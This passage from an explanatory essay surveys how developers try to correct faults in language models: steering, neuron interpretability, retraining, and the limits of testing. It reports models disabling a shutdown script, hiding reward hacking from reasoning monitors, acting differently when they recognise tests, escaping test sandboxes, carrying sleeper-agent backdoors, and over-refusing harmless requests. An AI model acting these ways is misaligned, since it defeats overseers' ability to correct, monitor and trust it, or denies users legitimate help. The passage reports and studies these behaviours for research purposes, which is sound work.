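The strongest evidence for steering comes from a method that acts on every layer at once. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with prompts labelled for a concept, sometimes as few as 64. At each layer, they train a detector that can learn curved boundaries as well as straight ones. They find the direction in which changing the activations most affects the detector's prediction, retrain the detector to give that direction more weight, and repeat. The direction that most affects the final detector's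 prediction becomes the layer's concept vector. To steer the model, they add each layer's vector to that layer's activations for every token, using the same strength throughout.

This method steered models towards different human and programming languages, particular sciences, Shakespearean English, and combinations of concepts. On a test of detecting invented information in answers, a detector using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B was 93.8% accurate. When asked directly, the same model was 60.0% accurate and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was 65.2% accurate. Ordinary logistic regression across all layers reached 93.5%, so the more elaborate detector was not the main reason for the improvement. As in the medical study, the detectors learned from labelled examples that the prompted models did not have.

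A later version of the research appeared in *Science* in 2026. In its abstract, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report that newer and larger models were more steerable across hundreds of concepts, and that steering could improve models' abilities beyond what standard prompting achieved. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method could activate concepts in ways that prompting could not. If steering improves with scale, the failures of models with 7 or 8 billion weights may be weak evidence about the models that companies deploy now.

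These findings conflict with the failures less than they seem to. Someone who wants Shakespearean English wants it in every sentence, so adding the same vector everywhere is right. But a correction usually has to change some answers and leave the rest alone. The shop's assistant should refuse only the refunds that customers are not owed, and a constant push against refunds would affect the others too. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the method to specific inputs among the next steps.

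Applying a constant steering vector is also useful in some tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic used steering before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering revealed the remaining misaligned behaviour but did not correct it. Developers have also begun to use such vectors during training.

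### If neurons turn out to be readable

Steering might work better if researchers knew more precisely what they were changing. Many have thought this would be hard because a single neuron, which produces one of the numbers in a layer's activations, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these meanings.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons make sense as they are. One neuron in an early image model had become a standard example of a confusing neuron because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames but not to rounded objects. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives an example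 from a language model, a chain in which a neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's main estimate, which comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and judged that about 90% had one main function. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Mowshowitz warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that a computation can be described as sparsely with a language model's feed-forward neurons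 as with autoencoder features.

Nanda told both critics and enthusiasts that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also objects that someone may understand only part of what a neuron does, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

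Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons might not be easy to correct. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* expresses the hope that developers with much better interpretability could simply turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception. That could work if a fault came from its own part of the model. But the shop's refund promises might come from neurons for politeness, agreement and refunds, all of which the assistant needs.

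In the two-dimensional example, both numbers are easy to interpret, since *h*₁ indicates danger and *h*₂ controls the alarm. A reader can see that the model misses dangerous cases because *h*₁ has no influence on the alarm. But neither number is faulty, and turning one up or down does not solve the problem. The model needs a new connection between them, which requires changing its weights or adding a rule from outside.

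A better reading of a model's internals could still show a developer whether a fault had its own component or came from a missing connection, and what else a proposed change might disturb. But Cammarata's figures count neurons with one main function, not faults corrected by changing those neurons. The fact-editing experiments are a reason for caution, because knowing where a model processed a fact barely helped researchers choose where to edit it.

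### Judging interpretability by what it achieves

Results like these had already led some interpretability researchers to change their approach. In late 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now prefers "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal, and recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones.

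The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but they often did poorly on practical tasks. Probes built on autoencoder features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better, though the team had expected them to, and autoencoders did not beat simple steering at suppressing Claude's awareness of being tested. The team still considers them useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda also used the Claude example to argue for simple methods.

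The post gives another example in which an explanation led to a correction. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Looking inside such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to shut down. They changed the prompt to say clearly that shutting down took priority, and the model then complied every time. The explanation identified something they could easily change, and changing it also tested whether the explanation was right.

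Critics responded that researchers cannot plan scientific breakthroughs this way, because people can rarely foresee the uses of a deep discovery. The team accepts that some people should keep doing open-ended research, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks such work already attracts more than its share of researchers, because they enjoy it.

Orgad and colleagues propose a checklist under which interventions should outperform prompting and fine-tuning, and they would apply a similar standard to all interpretability research. They call research actionable if its findings about a model guide a decision that serves a purpose outside interpretability. They would judge it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action works. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered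 them insufficiently actionable. However, Orgad and colleagues do not want to abandon exploratory research.

In the medical experiment, Basu and colleagues tested a prompt with an extra sentence about signs of urgency, but only on Steerling-8B. Their results therefore do not show whether the same sentence would have caught more hazards on Qwen than any of the steering methods did.

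## Retraining a model to remove a fault

Further training can build a missing connection like the one in the two-number example, even if the developer doesn't know where it belongs. The developer supplies examples or a grader, and the training procedure determines which weights to change. Orgad and colleagues observe that developers still align their models mainly in this way, by fine-tuning them and choosing their data. The drawback is that nobody directly chooses what else the training will change.

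### What one training step does

Suppose the developer trains the shop's model on a late refund request, *x*, with a polite refusal, *y*, as the example answer. The model gives that answer some probability, *p*(*y*|*x*). For every weight, the training procedure calculates how quickly log *p*(*y*|*x*) would rise if that weight increased slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient, *g*(*x*, *y*). In its simplest form, a training step moves all the weights a small distance along it:

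*θ*′ = *θ* + *η* *g*(*x*, *y*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the size of the step.

When the developer trains with rewards, the model writes *y* itself and a grader gives it a score, *r*. The simplest version of the step is

*θ*′ = *θ* + *η*(*r* − *b*) *g*(*x*, *y*),

where *b* is a typical score. Answers that score above *b* become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. Because the score is a single number for the whole answer, the step reinforces everything in a good answer, including habits the grader was never meant to encourage. A reward for playfulness can teach a model to mention goblins in this way.

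The new weights then apply to every input. For some other input *x*′ and answer *y*′, a step on an example answer changes log *p*(*y*′|*x*′) by approximately

*η* *g*(*x*, *y*) · *g*(*x*′, *y*′).

Training on one answer makes the other more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. How closely the gradients align depends on how the model has learned to process the two inputs, much as ROME's side effects depended on the overlap between keys.

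A model with only two weights can show the problem. It grants a refund with probability σ(*w*₁ + *w*₂*v*), where *v* is 1 for a valid request and 0 for a late one. Its weights start at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2. The developer trains it to refuse a late request, using a learning rate of *η* = 2, and repeats the training step.

| Training steps | Late requests granted | Valid requests granted |
|---|---|---|
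| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 39% | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 68% |
| 3 | 16% | 58% |

Training on late requests changes only *w*₁, but the model also uses *w*₁ for valid requests. With *w*₁ = −3 and *w*₂ = 6, it would follow the policy much better, granting 5% of late requests and 95% of valid ones. To learn these weights, it would also have to train on valid requests that end in a refund. Developers do mix in such examples, but they first have to realise which other behaviour is at risk.

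### Emergent misalignment

Retraining sometimes changes behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

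OpenAI researchers soon showed that insecure code was only one of many triggers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme as ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad training data.

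The same researchers found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training cannot fully explain it. Misalignment also spread when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, even though the model received only scores and no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that was easy to strengthen.

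These experiments deliberately reward or demonstrate bad answers, which a careful developer would not do. But models also learn to exploit faulty graders, known as reward hacking, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about such tricks and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. As the model began to cheat, its misalignment rose on all six of their evaluations, which covered behaviour as serious as sabotage. When the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models, the models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues also saw a more limited effect. A model trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined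 to sabotage oversight.

How much a model changes depends greatly on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any item on the subject of the training. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ after, its score was

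Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

the share of the possible worsening that took place. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which may be encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B's low score may be a result of how it was trained. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and in 48 of that model's 64 layers they did not apply it to the part that passes information between tokens. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

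Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on those questions, and found that the two models in a pair typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. A developer who retrains a model until it passes the test that revealed the fault may therefore have removed only the part of the fault that the test measures.

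### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after training on bad advice, then tested the top thousand by steering. Ten strongly affected misalignment, including several related to sarcasm. The strongest activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

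This suggests how the spread happens. In pre-training, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people and learns to imitate them. Training it on bad medical advice can strengthen a character who would give such advice, which can also change what the model says about money and dictators. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering well-behaved models with these features caused misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

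Misaligned models also lose some of their good character. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025) reports that the feature that lost the most activity is one that is strongly active at the start of the assistant's replies and in plain, practical explanations. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and made fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Weakening it in the original model did much less to cause misalignment, so the feature seems mainly to protect against it.

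Nadaf's experiments give the strongest evidence that these internal directions cause the spread, although they cover only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same text under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Four unrelated subjects produced similar sets of directions before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

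Nadaf also measured the kind of gradient overlap described above. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse. So the persona account explains much about where misalignment is represented, but in this model it does not reliably predict which data will cause it.

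Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, hoping one would teach the narrow task with less spread beyond it, but did not find a convincing one.

### Over-refusal and lost abilities

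The effects of training a model to behave better can also spread too far. The two-weight model learned to refuse valid refunds because it had only seen refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in language models. Models became substantially safer when just 3% of their fine-tuning examples, a few hundred in all, demonstrated safe behaviour. With too many such examples, they began to refuse harmless requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones. A model trained this way might refuse to explain how to kill a stalled computer program.

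The developer has to measure both how often the retrained model answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a safety test that contains only dangerous requests. It can be hard to predict whether retraining will make a model refuse more or less often. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, training on harmful or incorrect answers lowered Ministral-3-14B's refusal rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points but slightly raised the rates of the two Gemma 3 models.

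Fine-tuning can also erase abilities unrelated to the fault, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Orgad and colleagues list it among the problems that persist or even get worse as models grow. Domingues and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions. On average, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six models changed by less than two points. The share of answers that made sense fell in all eight models. It fell by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, even though that model's scores on the ability tests rose slightly, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed most of that damage. The fine-tunes were fairly light, with one pass through the data. The training examples were bad by design, so a repair on good data might do less harm.

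### When training hides the fault

The sleeper agents became better at concealing their behaviour when researchers trained against it. Training can also make a model conceal its behaviour by accident. This is especially damaging when the training affects the model's written reasoning, because that text is often the easiest explanation to obtain.

Google described such an accident in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking also reached the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Vincent Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking also became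 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone reading it would have thought that the penalty was working.

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The penalty only slightly reduced the number that the model openly mentioned, from about 89 to 80. It roughly quadrupled the number that the model did not mention and people could not see, from about 11 to 46.

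Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. But this was one small run, which Google analysed after the fact. To keep its models' reasoning useful for monitoring, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor, since training on a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons.

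Such a policy is easier to adopt than to carry out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function while training its Claude Mythos model. The same technical error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found and reported a separate, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence about why they act as they do, though it does not prove that they learned to conceal anything.

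A fault can also persist in situations the repair did not cover. When the Anthropic researchers gave their cheating model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Domingues and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some common remedies for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave again when the context contains certain triggers.

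### Repairs guided by an explanation

The simplest remedy for emergent misalignment is more fine-tuning. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. Fewer than 200 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but it was less effective against the insecure coding itself, which remained more likely than in the model retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour was still above its original level after longer retraining.

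This repair did not require any knowledge of persona features, but the features were useful for giving earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the misalignment test detected a problem only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the test still showed 0% misalignment. A developer who sees such a rise can examine the data before the behaviour appears. The researchers acknowledge that their case was easy, since they already knew what fault to look for and the fine-tune was brief and narrow. A developer looking for an unknown fault after months of varied training has a much harder task.

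Steering a misaligned model gives more mixed results than retraining it. Steering with OpenAI's assistant feature worked very well, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports partial success with an honesty direction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty made it more honest than the original, but 20.8% to 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, evidently because the fine-tuning had taught it more than dishonesty.

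Another approach is to find the examples or rewards that caused the fault and change them. An influence function estimates how much a training example *z* contributed to an error on a test case *t*. In the standard form, it is

−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where *L* is the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. It is essentially the overlap between two gradients again, with a correction for that curvature. A high value means that giving *z* more weight would make the error worse, so the developer should consider removing it. Orgad and colleagues cite a study of robots by Agia and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to find harmful demonstrations and got the best results then reported with only 33% of the original data.

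The estimate takes the least computation and is most reliable for small models. For a fault in a large product, a developer may do better with the kind of comparison OpenAI used to find its goblin reward. Developers can use it to examine rewards as well as examples, but only if the fault is a habit that someone can recognise in the text.

Anthropic's persona vectors can help when a fault is not obvious in the training data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues started with a description of a trait, such as flattery. They used a language model to write prompts that would encourage or discourage the trait, and built a steering vector from the activations that each set of prompts produced. The further fine-tuning moved a model along this vector, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. The researchers could also estimate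 this movement before training by comparing the answers in the training data with the model's own answers. This identified harmful examples that a language model had missed when checking the text.

The researchers also used the vectors during training. To keep a model from becoming flattering, they steered it *towards* flattery while it trained and stopped when training ended. Because the steering already produces the flattery in the training examples, training changes the weights less to produce it. This preserved the models' general abilities better than letting the trait develop and steering against it afterwards.

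In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training prevented all measured misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That behaviour was bad advice, so the loss did not matter, but a developer trying to teach something useful without a side effect might lose the useful behaviour too. Nadaf's results also favour acting early, because three attempts to edit the weights after training left the tendency in place. Removing the same directions from the gradient failed as well, with 26.6% of answers misaligned against 26.7% without the intervention. Knowing which directions mattered was not enough to correct the model, because interventions based on that knowledge worked on the activations but not on the weights.

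Perhaps the neatest repair is to change the training prompt. If a model becomes misaligned because it learns that it is the kind of system that cheats, the developer can change what cheating implies about it. The Anthropic researchers told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Betley's security course had worked similarly, by giving insecure code an innocent purpose.

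Ordinary safety training on chat conversations had not removed the misalignment in agent tasks, so the explanation worked clearly better here than plain retraining. But the prompt only limits the spread of a fault. The model still cheats, and the developer has to repair the grader to stop it.

### What retraining costs

Retraining can take little work, as the repair with fewer than 200 examples shows. Checking its effects takes more. The tests devised by Domingues and colleagues require up to ten answers to each of 3,202 items, or up to about 32,000 answers per model, which two other models then have to score. Even at that scale, their resources allowed only one training run for each combination of model and dataset. Another run on the same data might have turned out differently, so a developer who adjusts a repair and trains again has to repeat all the tests.

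A cheap repair may not fix a fault that comes from an early stage of training, and starting again is rarely attractive. Google did abandon Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, after announcing it in May for release in June. Training a model of similar power can cost up to $400 million, excluding the salaries of the people who train it, according to an estimate by Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Most developers will try hard to repair a model before abandoning it.

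The next model may then need the same repair. A persona vector is a direction in one model's activations, so the developer has to calculate it again for a successor. Developers can reuse corrected data and graders, but only for models that have not yet started training, which is why OpenAI's came too late for GPT-5.5. Old behaviour can also carry over, because developers often train new models on answers and reasoning written by earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers this a likely way for behaviours and goals to pass between models. It cites experiments in which goals passed through written reasoning even after researchers had tried to filter them out. Developers mostly select such text because it solves problems correctly, which may not be enough to stop the transfer. A developer that removes a fault from its current model may therefore also have to trace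 which of the old model's answers are already in the training data for the next one.

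## Why examples cannot cover an open-ended range of inputs

Whether a developer retrains a model on example answers or on rewards, someone has to choose the training inputs before knowing what users will type. This hardly matters for some tasks, such as sorting an insurer's scanned forms into ten types. Handwriting and smudges vary endlessly, so nobody could list every possible scan, but the model can give only ten answers and can mistake one type for another in only 10 × 9 = 90 ways. Every form has one right answer, which a clerk can check at a glance. Next month's forms will look much like last month's, and hardly anyone gains by designing a form to fool the model. The insurer can therefore estimate how many mistakes to expect by testing the model on a few thousand old forms.

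Customers can write anything to the shop's assistant, its reply can be any text, and two sensible managers may disagree about which reply is best. Some customers also profit from its mistakes. The assistant has an open-ended input space, meaning that the possible inputs are too many and too varied to list or sample representatively in advance.

### Counting the inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of a sentence. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10²⁰ strings would remain. A product that handled 100 million different messages a day would need about 2.7 billion years to get through them.

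This count exaggerates the difficulty, because many messages differ only in wording. A model that can handle "I want a refund" will usually handle "please refund me". The shop needs to cover different situations. Suppose it lists 20 circumstances that could each be present or absent and could affect a refund, such as a late request, a faulty item or a missing receipt. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. If circumstances interacted only in pairs, the shop could use a technique from software testing to choose eight conversations that cover every combination of presence and absence for every pair.

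The shop could handle the number of cases if its list covered every circumstance, but a customer may bring one that isn't among the twenty it wrote down. The customer may have bought the item for a wedding that never took place, or may paste in an email that seems to come from the shop's own manager.

The second customer may be looking for a gap in the rules. Such attempts might make up one in a million messages in an ordinary sample. But a customer who finds a message that produces a refund can send it again and post it online, and it may be common the next day. How often people send a message depends partly on what they get from it, and a sample of last month's messages can't show that.

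### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list the inputs that a general assistant will meet.
2. Fine-tuning specifies the model's behaviour only on the inputs in the training examples.
3. On all other inputs, behaviour depends on how the model generalises, and nobody specifies that.
4. Therefore, no set of examples chosen in advance guarantees how the model will behave.

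Every language model has a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, but any product that accepts free text has too many to list in practice. If a deployer replaces the text box with a menu, all the inputs users can choose can be listed, even though the product still runs on a language model.

Fine-tuning a model on an example makes the example answer more probable but not certain. Products usually let the model choose each token partly at random, so it may give a different answer even to an input it was trained on.

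The argument depends mostly on the claim about generalisation, and the refund model with two weights shows why. The model uses *w*₁ for every request but *w*₂ only for valid ones, so late requests provide no evidence about *w*₂. With *w*₁ = −3, the model grants 5% of late requests whatever *w*₂ is, but it grants 95% of valid requests if *w*₂ is 6 and only 5% if *w*₂ is 0. Testing more late requests, however many, would not distinguish these two versions.

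A few examples are sometimes enough. In the same model, the developer can measure how it treats each kind of request and work out both weights, which fully determine its behaviour. This is possible because the model has a simple structure that the developer knows. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a comparable account of how they produce its behaviour. The sleeper agents wrote secure code whenever the year was 2023, so no number of tests with that date would have exposed them.

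Developers can influence how a model generalizes from examples, but this influence is much weaker than a specification. They choose the pre-training data, and research on emergent misalignment shows that they can partly predict how training on a narrow task will affect the model's behavior on other tasks.

When a product takes free text and nobody fully understands its model, examples cannot guarantee how the model will behave on every input. People often manage without such guarantees. A shop trains new employees on a few dozen cases and trusts them with the rest. One difference is that copies of a model all share the same blind spots, which a group of employees does not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a malicious email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every AI agent that summarises it.

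### How much a clean test proves

A developer who cannot get a guarantee can still estimate how often the model fails. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 representative test conversations and finds no failures. By the same reasoning as the sampling bounds for controllability, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. When no test fails, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

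| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

To get the last column down to one, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, three times the number of conversations it is worried about. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But if one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, 10,000 tests will find nothing about 90% of the time, and the product will then fail about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. Those failures would do little harm if they were stray mentions of goblins, but they could do serious harm if they were dangerous medical advice.

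When Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the assessment of Fable 5.1, the review noted thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterise behaviours that rare, and that this was an inherent limitation of testing behaviour. Its monitoring of internal use had found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A rate just under that would still mean almost 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

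The table also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. It may not, and tests can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is in use. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during security evaluations in July 2026, but IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the real product's software and system prompt. The opposite worry, that a model looks safer in tests, applies to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

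### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely the model is to fail. A model may refuse a harmful request a hundred times in a row and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test input and focus on the highest values, where much of the risk lies.

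These high values grow in a regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one input in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor. Equivalently, the score −log(−log *p*) of the most dangerous inputs, where *p* is an input's elicitation probability, rises in a roughly straight line with log *n*. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

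For example, suppose that one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. If it keeps shrinking by two-thirds, the forecast is as follows:

| One input in | Exponent | Chance of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
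| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might well have approved the model.

The main experiments used several Claude models from 2024 and machine-written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, these experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

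The method also worked when users had no bad intentions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast the highest probability that any of these prompts would make the model choose a misaligned action, such as gaining power, in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points.

Small risks also add up when no single input is dangerous. If each of 100 million messages had a one-in-100-million chance of producing a particular output, the chance of it appearing at least once would be 63%.

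The forecasts depend on conditions that a product may not meet. Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The shop could use last month's messages to forecast how often its assistant will promise a wrongful refund, but the forecast would hold only until customers found a new trick. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, although they expect the trend to continue beyond that. The method also needs a way to recognise the behaviour, so it cannot forecast a fault that nobody has thought to define.

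### A theorem about prompts that undo alignment

An attacker does not have to wait for the worst message in a million to turn up by chance. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can bring back any tendency that training has weakened but not removed. They write the model's output as a mixture of two components:

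*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

*P*₋ is the badly behaved component, *P*₊ is the well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight on *P*₋ before any prompt. After good safety training, *α* is tiny.

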